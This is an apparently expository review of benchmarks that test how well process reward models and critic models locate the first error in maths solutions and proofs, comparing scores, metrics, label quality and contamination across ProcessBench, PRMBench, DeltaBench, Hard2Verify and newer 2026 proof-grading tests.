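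Since ε appears in both formulas, lowering it helps on both groups of solutions. The next table assumes that every solution has eight steps and that each error follows four correct steps.

| False-alarm rate ε | Catch rate c | Correct solutions accepted | Errors located | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 66% | 65% | 65.7 |
| 5% | 100% | 66% | 81% | 73.1 |
| 1% | 80% | 92% | 77% | 83.9 |

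Here, reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% is worth more than twice as much as catching every error. In practice the two rates are linked. When Zhou and colleagues made a judge uniformly stricter or more lenient, its accuracy tended to rise on one group of solutions and fall on the other.

Longer solutions also lower the score, even when the individual steps are no harder to judge. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* accepted 91.7% of correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. Under the model, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.7% per step. At the same rate, it would accept about 86% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps, but it accepted 71%. Length would therefore account for about a quarter of the fall, and most of the rest presumably comes from steps that are harder to judge.

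The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. One judge reads all the steps, and an unfamiliar notation or method may lead it to reject several in the same solution. False alarms are then concentrated in fewer solutions, so more correct solutions pass than the formula predicts. For example, suppose the false-alarm rate per step is 10% on half of the solutions and zero on the other half. The average is still 5%, but the judge accepts 72% of correct eight-step solutions instead of 66%.

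The formulas fit judges that assess steps one at a time better than they fit critic models. Yeadon's group compared the two approaches by showing the same eight models physics solutions either whole or one step at a time. On average, the models located 26% of errors with the whole solution and 20% step by step. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compounding, because the step-by-step version also hid the later steps.

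False-alarm rates differ widely between judges. Judging step by step, Anthropic's Fable 5 raised a false alarm on 3% of the sound solutions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 82%. If those solutions had about ten steps each, the rates per step were roughly 0.3% and 16%. Neither model raised more false alarms this way than when it read the whole solution. For a judge as accurate as Fable 5, the chance of a false alarm stays small even when it compounds over a solution of this length.

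### What the score leaves out

A verdict one step away from the labelled error lowers A_err as much as a verdict of "no error", although Zhou's group distinguishes between rejecting a flawed solution at the wrong step and accepting it. Two judges that each locate half of the errors would have the same A_err, even if one accepted the remaining flawed solutions and the other rejected them at the wrong step. The second would be much safer for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a solution.

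Without the reference answer, the eight models in the physics study missed 38% of the errors and placed another 36% at the wrong step, more often too late than too early. Scoring by exact location counts all of these as failures, although in nearly half of them the model did report an error.

Giving credit for near misses would make it easier to score by luck. When Yeadon and colleagues also accepted verdicts one step away from the label, the models' success rate rose by 11 percentage points. It would have risen by 14 if the models had rejected the same solutions but chosen the steps at random. The near misses were therefore not evidence that the models had almost found the error.

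Because the labels stop at the first error, finding or missing a second, independent mistake doesn't affect a judge's score. A judge can also return the right index for a bad reason. In a five-step solution that contains an error, a judge that picks a step at random has a one-in-five chance of being right. Checking the reason would require a record of what was wrong, which ProcessBench doesn't include. In *LSR-Ben*, annotators record the type of each error as well as its location, so a judge's diagnosis could be compared with theirs.

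A_err also combines accuracy on solutions with a wrong final answer and solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. Those with the right answer make up 3% of the erroneous solutions in GSM8K and 34% in Omni-MATH. A judge could do well on solutions with a wrong answer by solving the problem itself and treating a different answer as a sign of error, but this doesn't help when the final answer is right. The dataset marks whether each final answer is correct, so researchers could report the two accuracies separately, as Yeadon's group recommends for tests of this kind.

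## What judges score on ProcessBench and how far the scores compare

OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2024, and no later judge in this table has scored higher. Most of the later scores come from the teams that built the judges, but those for GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus come from Fan and colleagues, who developed TIPS.

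| Date | Judge | Kind | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Math-Shepherd, 7B | PRM, rollout labels | 31.5 |
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, one answer | Critic | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | Critic, reasoning model | 71.5 |
| December 2024 | o1-mini, one answer | Critic, reasoning model | 87.9 |
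| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | PRM, filtered labels | 73.5 |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | PRM, filtered labels | 78.3 |
| April 2025 | GenPRM, 7B | Generative judge | 75.2 (80.5 with eight votes) |
| August 2025 | StepWiser, 7B | Generative judge | 61.9 (64.1 with eight votes) |
| September 2026 | Reasoning State Propagation, 4B | PRM, human labels and final answers | 65.8 |
| September 2026 | TIPS, 4B | Generative judge | 85.2 |
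| September 2026 | GPT-5.4-Instruct | Critic | 79.4 |
| September 2026 | Claude-4.7-Opus | Critic | 79.3 |
| October 2026 | Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K (*LeanPRM*) | Generative judge | 83.0 |

The two general models from 2026 score lower than o1-mini, from 2024, but this is weak evidence that general models have become worse at finding errors. Fan's group lists the same 87.9 for o1-mini as Zheng's group, so it probably copied the figure instead of running the model again with its own prompt. The GPT-5.4 version is also labelled "Instruct", which suggests that it answers without long reasoning.

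### Harder problems, lower scores

Nearly every judge tested in 2024 did worse on competition problems than on grade-school ones. The next table compares the easiest subset, GSM8K, with Omni-MATH, where the experts disagreed most.

| Judge | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 82.9% | 14.0% | 41.9% |
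| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5% | 96.9% | 28.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The judges fail in different ways as the problems get harder. Llama-3.3 and the PRM trained on human labels still accept most correct solutions but miss many more errors. GPT-4o and QwQ find more of the errors but reject about a third of the correct solutions. Skywork's PRM does badly at both tasks. The combined score can hide such differences. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B both scored 46.7, although Llama-3.1 accepted 69.9% of the correct solutions and Llama-3.3 accepted 94.1%.

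Zheng and colleagues blame the early PRMs' weakness on rollout labels, which may not generalise to steps written by other models and count flawed working as correct when it reaches the right answer. The PRM trained on human labels scored more than twice as high as Skywork's 7B model on both of the hardest subsets, which supports this explanation.

Critics can work through a solution before they answer, but in 2024 this helped only the larger models. Among the general-purpose Llama and Qwen models and Qwen's coding models, the five critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters had average scores from 5.1 to 32.6. The rollout-trained PRMs, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, had average scores from 26.6 to 42.1. The critics that clearly beat these PRMs were mostly much larger.

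*LSR-Ben*, which tests judges on science and logic, found that general models tend to report too many errors and PRMs too few. The 2024 maths results don't fit that pattern well. Llama-3.3 was one of the most lenient judges, while Skywork's PRM rejected more than half of the correct solutions on the two hardest subsets.

### Votes, prompts and thresholds

QwQ-32B-Preview's 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight answers, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini gave one answer each. Zheng and colleagues also report results for the open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and gives a single answer. QwQ's four subset scores average 49.1 this way, below GPT-4o's 61.9. The conclusion that QwQ could compete with GPT-4o as a critic therefore depends on the majority vote. Part of the 22-point difference between QwQ's two scores may come from greedy decoding itself,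 because it can make reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves.

Voting doesn't help every model. It raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average from 58.5 to 61.2 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 44.2 to 52.7, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 32.6. The 7B model accepted 66.3% of the correct GSM8K solutions with greedy decoding but 33.2% with eight votes, so voting seems to have strengthened a tendency to reject.

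How a model gives its verdict can matter as much as the number of votes. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averages 50.5 with greedy decoding when it writes out its analysis as a critic, but it averaged only 37 when Gadetsky and colleagues read its verdicts directly from the probabilities of "+" and "−". Their unsupervised PRM, built from the same model, reached 48, slightly below the written critic, which needs much more compute.

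Scores also depend on what the judge is asked. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B only erroneous solutions and asked which step was the first error. The model located 52.0% of the errors in a sample of 200 from GSM8K. Under the usual ProcessBench prompt, which allows the answer "no error", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct located 36.7% with greedy decoding and 40.6% with eight votes. Being told that a solution contains an error probably makes the task easier, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

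Scores also differ because some thresholds were tuned on part of the test. Jia and colleagues tuned them only for three competitors, OmegaPRM, ImplicitPRM and PQM, so any advantage from the tuning went to those models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* also tuned the method of turning scores into verdicts, separately for each model. *LSR-Ben* uses a cleaner procedure on its own test, choosing the threshold on 40 solutions per subject, half of them flawed, and leaving those out of the final score.

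Even the same PRM can get different scores in different papers. Zhang and colleagues reported 73.5 for their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, while Gan and colleagues list it at 70.5. A judge's lead of one or two points may also disappear on a new sample of solutions. If a judge is right on about 60% of both kinds of solution in every subset, the standard error of its average score is about one point, assuming independent results.

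### StepWiser's groups don't match ProcessBench's

ProcessBench groups solutions by whether the experts found an error. Xiong and colleagues describe StepWiser's score differently, as the harmonic mean of accuracy on problems with correct final answers and accuracy on problems with incorrect ones. The numbers in their tables suggest that they did group solutions by final answer, rather than just describing the score loosely.

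The StepWiser tables include accuracies of 80.0% and 80.5% for ProcessBench's fully correct GSM8K solutions. ProcessBench has 193 of these solutions, so neither figure is possible. Accepting 154 gives 79.8%, and accepting 155 gives 80.3%. Both reported figures fit a group of 200, with 160 and 161 solutions accepted. In the detailed table, every GSM8K accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%, which fits groups of 200, and every other accuracy is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits groups of 500. These sizes match ProcessBench's split by final answer, which has 200 right-answer and 200 wrong-answer solutions for GSM8K and 500 of each for every other subset.

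Three baselines in the StepWiser comparison match Zheng's published scores exactly on all four subsets, so Xiong's team appears to have copied those scores. Zheng's scores use the experts' groups, so StepWiser and these baselines seem to have been scored on different groupings. This is an inference from the tables, and how much the difference affects the comparison is unknown.

On GSM8K the effect should be small, because only 7 of the 200 right-answer solutions contain an error. On Omni-MATH, 259 of 500 do. Llama-3.3-70B's results show what regrouping could do there. Suppose it locates errors equally often whether the final answer is right or wrong. Its accuracy on the right-answer group would then be

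(0.905 × 241 + 0.282 × 259) / 500 = 58%,

and its Omni-MATH score would fall from 43 to 38. In this case regrouping makes a judge look worse. The effect could be different if Xiong's group treated every right-answer solution as free of errors.

StepWiser leads Skywork's PRM by only 1.6 points on GSM8K, where the grouping hardly matters, and by about 31 points on each of the two hardest subsets. Regrouping might change those larger leads by several points but is unlikely to fully explain them. Comparisons between versions of StepWiser are more reliable because they appear to use the same groups.

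### The right step for the wrong reason

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested whether a judge could earn points on ProcessBench without understanding the errors, by guessing their location from position alone. Such guessing did no better than chance. On the GSM8K subset, the best positional guess was right 19.3% of the time, against 52.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.5% for Mistral-Small-24B. Both models also beat positional guessing on the other three subsets.

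A judge that reads the solution and chooses the right step can still misidentify the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples, all of which count as correct under the usual rule because the judge chose the right step. In a problem about handshakes, it chose step 2, as the human annotator had, but its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a problem about a triangle with perpendicular medians, it missed the faulty use of Pythagoras' theorem. In a problem about a geometric series, it got the sum wrong.

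The group therefore made the test stricter by requiring the judge to supply a correction that leads to a valid solution. It also relaxed the test by accepting a verdict one step away from the label. The next table compares scores under the usual rule and the group's rule. Qwen's scores under the usual rule are from greedy decoding.

| Judge and rule | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
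|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, usual | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| o1-mini, with correction | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, usual | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with correction | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 41.3 |

Both models lose only five to seven points on GSM8K, but o1-mini loses 44 on Omni-MATH and Qwen loses 29. The stricter rule measures a mixture of finding errors and solving problems, so these losses are not the share of verdicts given for a wrong reason. To correct a solution to an Olympiad problem, the judge has to solve the rest of the problem, which can be much harder than seeing that one step is false. A reader who spots a division by zero has found a real error, even if they can't finish the proof. A judge could also ignore the faulty step, solve the problem its own way and pass. Solving ability probably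 matters most on the hardest subsets.

Tang and colleagues were mainly interested in training. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct reference solution while it critiqued other solutions, kept the critiques whose corrections the model judged valid, and trained the model on those critiques without the references. Its average under the stricter rule rose from 41.3 to 50.1. Before this training, the model often approved wrong steps when it had no reference solution.

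### Doubtful labels

A judge can also be marked wrong when its verdict is defensible. Tang and colleagues relaxed the rule on location because they disagreed with some of the human labels, or thought two neighbouring steps were equally good choices. In a probability problem, the annotator marked step 2, but Tang and colleagues traced the mistake to an overcount in step 1. In a problem about remainders, the solution introduced a false pattern in step 3 and applied it in step 4, and they thought either step could be the error. They give three such examples but don't estimate how common these cases are.

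Accepting a neighbouring step is a crude remedy because it also rewards lucky guesses, as Yeadon and colleagues found with physics solutions. The experts' votes in ProcessBench would allow a more precise one. Among the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, two of the five experts disagreed with the label on about 202, and o1-mini failed to locate the error in about 191. These may not be the same solutions, but comparing a judge's accuracy on contested and uncontested labels would show how many of its apparent failures involve labels that the experts also disagreed about.

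### Overlap with training data

ProcessBench's MATH problems come from the original MATH test set, and PRM800K uses 4,500 of those 5,000 problems for training. If ProcessBench drew its MATH problems evenly from that set, about nine in ten are also in PRM800K's training set. The solutions differ because other models wrote them, but a PRM trained on PRM800K could still have learned a problem's right answer or its typical mistakes.

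Zheng and colleagues removed the problems that PRM800K shares with ProcessBench before training their PRM on PRM800K. Gan's group checked that its training data excluded MATH-500, but describes no such check for ProcessBench. The group's standard PRM, trained on a fifth of PRM800K, scored 60.3 on ProcessBench's MATH subset, compared with 62.6 for Zheng's PRM. The overlap gave it no obvious advantage, but the two PRMs also had different base models and amounts of training data. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the shared problems.

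Zheng's group published ProcessBench's solutions and labels in December 2024, so both may have contaminated the training data of later general models. This couldn't have helped o1-mini, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, although its training data may have included the underlying problems. On GSM8K, the easiest subset, o1-mini failed to locate 23 of the 207 errors and wrongly rejected only 4 of the 193 correct solutions, which leaves little room for progress.

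## Tests with long traces, planted errors and Olympiad proofs

Three tests go beyond the short solutions and first-error labels of ProcessBench. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) planted errors of named types in correct solutions to build *PRMBench*. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from the long traces of reasoning models. Pandit and colleagues (2025) built Hard2Verify from solutions to recent Olympiad problems.

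| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | DeltaBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,400 solutions | 6,216 solutions | 1,236 traces | 200 solutions |
| Average length | 7.1 steps | 13.4 steps | 16 sections | 9.3 steps |
| Errors | Natural | Planted | Natural | Natural |
| What the judge must find | First error | Every faulty step | Every faulty section | Every faulty step, or the first |
| Main metric | Harmonic mean of two accuracies | PRMScore | Macro-F1 | Harmonic mean of two accuracies |

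### PRMBench: errors of known types

Song's group took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include errors of a chosen type. The benchmark has nine categories in three groups:

- **Simplicity:** redundant steps, and circular reasoning that returns to an earlier step.
- **Soundness:** statements that contradict known facts, steps that contradict each other, rules borrowed from a domain where they hold, and false claims made with great confidence.
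- **Sensitivity:** missing conditions, subtly altered statements that still look right, and correct alternative solutions.

The last category contains no errors and tests whether a judge accepts an unfamiliar but valid method. Several models score 100 on it, as would a judge that accepts everything.

The judge labels every step. Its overall score is

PRMScore = w₁ × F1_neg + w₂ × F1,

where F1 measures how well it recognises correct steps and F1_neg how well it recognises faulty ones. Both are the usual F1, based on precision and recall. The group chose the weights to separate the tested models as widely as possible. Random labels score 50.

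Three volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 solutions. The best models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 68.8, although o1-mini judged only 394 solutions. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2.

Scores for each error type show which errors a judge misses. Qwen's 72B PRM scored 78.6 on overconfident false claims, 60.3 on missing conditions and 50.4 on redundant steps. The last score is no better than chance, but a redundant step can be true and valid, so training a PRM to recognise mistakes gives it little basis for rejecting one.

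PRMBench also grades each step separately, so an early false alarm counts as only one error. These grades show how lenient some judges are. ReasonEval-7B, an open PRM, was right on 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the faulty ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%.

### Whether planted errors are a fair test

Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may differ from those that models make naturally. An example from PRMBench supports them. The problem asks for the product

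(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8),

which equals 1/8. The first seven steps correctly reduce it to sin²(π/8) sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then planted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, although the problem needs a product. The solution drops the detour, states the right answer and ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value" of the product. A model that had made the error unknowingly would be unlikely to write that.

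The labels in this example are also debatable. Step 9 states the sum formula correctly, but PRMBench marks the step as wrong because the formula doesn't belong in the solution. Gemini accepted the step and lost credit for it. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark and approved over 92% of the planted errors in that sample, so several hundred of the 6,216 solutions may contain unsuitable errors.

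Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that planting errors lets researchers choose the type and severity of each one, whereas natural mistakes come in whatever mixture the models produce. In their own comparison, however, models agreed better with the reference grades when Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors than when people had, which suggests that Claude's errors were easier to grade.

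*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tested four newer models as judges on PRMBench, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, with and without the correct final answer. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and a negligible one in the twelfth. This is unsurprising for redundant and circular steps, because they leave the answer unchanged.

### DeltaBench: every faulty section of a long trace

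DeltaBench's traces come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of the 1,236 problems, 562 are in mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens. He et al. split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each with its own sub-task. Automatic checks first selected traces that probably contained errors, and graduates in the relevant subjects then marked every section.

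The annotators also recorded whether each section was useful and whether any reflection in it (where the model reconsiders its work) succeeded. They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant, and about 68% of the reflections didn't lead to the right answer. Researchers would learn little about either problem from short solutions by models that rarely reconsider their work.

A critic model reads the whole trace and lists the faulty sections. The benchmark computes an F1 for each trace, from the precision and recall of that list, and averages these to get the macro-F1. For PRMs, He and colleagues thought that a threshold tuned on short solutions would be unreliable. They instead flagged every section whose score fell below

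t = μ − σ,

where μ is the mean of the PRM's scores across the dataset and σ is their standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 16% of the sections however many were faulty.

A second metric needs no threshold. HitRate@k takes the k sections with the lowest scores, S_k, and compares them with the set of faulty sections, E:

HitRate@k = |S_k ∩ E| / min(k, |E|).

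Suppose sections 5, 9 and 12 are faulty and the PRM gives its three lowest scores to sections 5, 7 and 12. Then HitRate@3 is 2/3. If section 5 has the lowest score, HitRate@1 is 1.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 | HitRate@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 | – |
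| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | – |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 11.7 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 31.6 |

These scores date from February 2025. Even the best critic, GPT-4-turbo, raised more false alarms than correct ones. o1-mini's score of 19.9 is the most surprising, since it scored 87.9 on ProcessBench. It scored even lower on the mathematics problems alone, at 16.7, so the mixture of subjects doesn't explain the gap.

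He and colleagues conclude that the two metrics rank PRMs similarly, but this does not hold at the bottom of the table. Skywork's PRM has a far lower macro-F1 than the Llama-based PRM but gives its lowest score to a faulty section two and a half times as often. Part of its poor macro-F1 therefore comes from the μ − σ threshold, which discards useful information in its scores.

Critics got worse as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000, while PRMs held steady at a lower level. He and colleagues attribute the difference to PRMs scoring one section after another instead of assessing the whole trace at once. However, many PRMs can't process the longest traces. Liao and colleagues note that most open PRMs have short context windows, such as 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models may generate 32,000.

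Critic models were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3's F1 scores were 36% and 23% respectively. Reasoning models were worse at criticising their own traces than those of other models, with a drop of 36% for DeepSeek-R1. R1's errors could be harder for any judge to find, which may explain some of that drop.

Later results don't all use the same scale. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists DeltaBench scores as the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on faulty ones. By this measure, Math-Shepherd's PRM gets 14.3, because it flags 98.8% of faulty steps but accepts only 7.7% of correct ones. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) reports macro-F1 for GPT-4o-mini and finds that it did poorly when judging a whole trace at once. The paper's own method, which checks whether each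 claim follows from what came before, did better.

### Hard2Verify: frontier models on Olympiad problems

Pandit's group collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Open-ended questions make up 78.5% of the items, so a judge can't pass by recalling a short answer. Marking the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step including reviews. The experts accepted 58% of the steps. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

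The benchmark has three tasks for a judge: labelling each step, deciding whether the whole solution is correct, and finding the first error. In the second task, rejecting any step counts as rejecting the solution. All three tasks are scored with the same harmonic mean as ProcessBench.

| Judge | Single steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
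| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Judges score higher when grading whole solutions than when finding the first error, because grading a whole solution doesn't require them to locate the mistake. Labelling single steps is also easier than it looks, because steps that depend on a mistake count as wrong too. A judge that recognises one error can therefore label several later steps correctly by following its consequences.

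On the first-error task, Qwen's 72B PRM fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3 fell from 58.0 to 2.5. According to Pandit and colleagues, weaker judges fail because they accept nearly every step. Accuracies worked out from their published averages suggest that the PRM accepted about 90% of the correct steps but caught only 22% of the faulty ones. They also suggest that, on the first-error task, it accepted about 56% of correct solutions and located 28% of errors. Missed errors are therefore the larger problem, but a 10% false-alarm rate per step also adds up over a whole solution.

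One accepted error was in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a 2023 Olympiad shortlist problem. The solution showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning the unsupported generalisation.

### Asking for an index or for every verdict

The first-error scores above come from asking the critics directly for the index of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. Pandit's group also asked them to label every step and took the first rejected step as the answer. This raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Of the 23 critics, 12 improved and 11 got worse. The group suggests that labelling every step makes models inspect each one more closely, which helps only those able to judge individual steps.

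Longer reasoning helped more than majority voting. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120B's single-step score from 61.5 to 74.6 and the 20B version's from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 low-effort answers from the 20B model didn't meaningfully improve its score. Pandit and colleagues think that several rushed checks can't replace one careful check, because each step builds on the last.

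The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own and each other's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Those errors seem hard to spot in general, so Gemini's low detection rate on them isn't clear evidence of a bias towards its own work.

Pandit's group also compared the share of steps a model got right when solving a problem with the share it labelled correctly when checking that solution. The second share was usually higher, which the group takes as a hopeful sign that a judge need not be as strong as the solver. But this is an easy test to pass, because a model that accepted all its own steps would get the same score on both. A higher second share means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

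### Proof grading in 2026

Some newer tests fall outside mathematics. For example, in *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,509 steps by AI agents that use tools, and gave reasonable exploration a neutral label. Within mathematics, researchers have turned to advanced proofs.

The July benchmark *AdvancedMathBench* includes VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Its designers rejected first-error labels because such a label could mark a slip in notation several steps before the gap that ruins the proof. Experts instead read the whole proof and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a small correction or an added justification can fix.

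A judge has to label the proof valid or invalid and explain why. gpt-oss-120B grades the explanations, and its grades matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. The last two columns give the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, first for the verdict alone and then with the explanation included.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation |
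|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

GPT-5.5 rejected about 11 of every 15 invalid proofs, but adequately explained the error in only about 8 of those 11. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, accepted most of the invalid proofs. The scores probably understate how well the models judge ordinary proofs, because the test's designers preferred proofs on which a verifier had given conflicting verdicts.

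On 31 doctoral-level problems in VerifierBench, models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also tended to reject more valid proofs, so the correlation between proof-writing ability and overall judging score was only 0.21.

Competition markers give partial credit, which requires a judgement about how serious an error is. For the test by Ospanov's group, Trojan-Bench, people planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and models graded them from 0 to 7. The main metric, quadratic weighted kappa, is

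QWK = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49.

O_ij is the number of times one marker gives grade i and the other gives grade j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Because the difference is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Agreement between two experts was 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, and without them the best model reached 0.53. The reference should help considerably, since the graded solutions are altered versions of it. In the main comparison, with 16 votes and the reference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.45. Gemini also gave marks that were 1.4 points too high on average.

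Ospanov and colleagues improved Gemini's figure to 0.63 by having the model write a defence of each possible grade and then repeatedly rate how fair the defences are. It rates promising or little-tested defences more often. The test has only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

Formal proof checking can also help a judge find the first error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithSieve* on 350 Olympiad and 200 university-level problems with expert-checked labels. GPT-5.4 alone correctly identified the first faulty step, or the absence of one, in 72.3% of the Olympiad proofs and 75.0% of the university-level proofs. FaithSieve, which adds evidence from Lean, raised these figures to 81.4% and 84.5%. These results are plain accuracies, so they aren't comparable with scores on ProcessBench or Hard2Verify.

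If a proof goes from a to b and from b to c, Lean might prove c directly from a, which would hide a mistake about b. FaithSieve therefore breaks each step into smaller inferences and checks the suspicious ones separately. The translation into Lean might also drop an assumption or reverse an implication, so that Lean proves a different claim. A language model therefore compares the premises and conclusion of the original with those of the translation, and FaithSieve relies on Lean's result only if they match closely enough.

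*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. It uses a stricter measure, counting a proof only if all its marked errors are found. By this measure, the method only matched the baseline on Hard2Verify but did better than the baseline on ArxivMathGradingBench, which uses research papers.

Test sets of research-level proofs are still very small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) collected 21 proofs that experts had firmly classified as valid or invalid, some of them from OpenAI's models and the AI system Aletheia. Its step-checking agent failed to verify three of the valid proofs. It also struggled with flawed proofs that were rigorous except for false mathematical claims unfamiliar to the model. The judge has to know that such a claim is false, because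 checking that each step follows from the last doesn't expose the error.

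## Whether finding errors helps to choose and train solutions

Most people who use a judge want to locate errors only as a way to get better solutions. They may use the judge to choose among finished solutions, redirect a solver while it writes, or train the solver. Different mistakes by the judge are tolerable in each use, so a high ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee that a judge will be useful.

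### Combining step scores

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, but a process reward model (PRM) gives one per step. The table shows four common ways to combine the step scores, using the invented scores for the cosine solution (0.98, 0.96, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10).

| Rule | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.002 | Falls as a solution gets longer, even if every step is sound |
| Minimum | 0.05 | Depends on a single step, so one false alarm can sink a solution |
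| Last score | 0.10 | Misses an early error unless the last score reflects it |
| Average | 0.50 | Lets sound steps hide a fatal one |

The method of combining step scores can change which solution is chosen. A solution with ten sound steps, each scored 0.95, has a product of 0.60. A three-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95 has a product of 0.63, so it ranks higher despite its doubtful middle step. The longer solution ranks higher if the minimum or the average is used instead.

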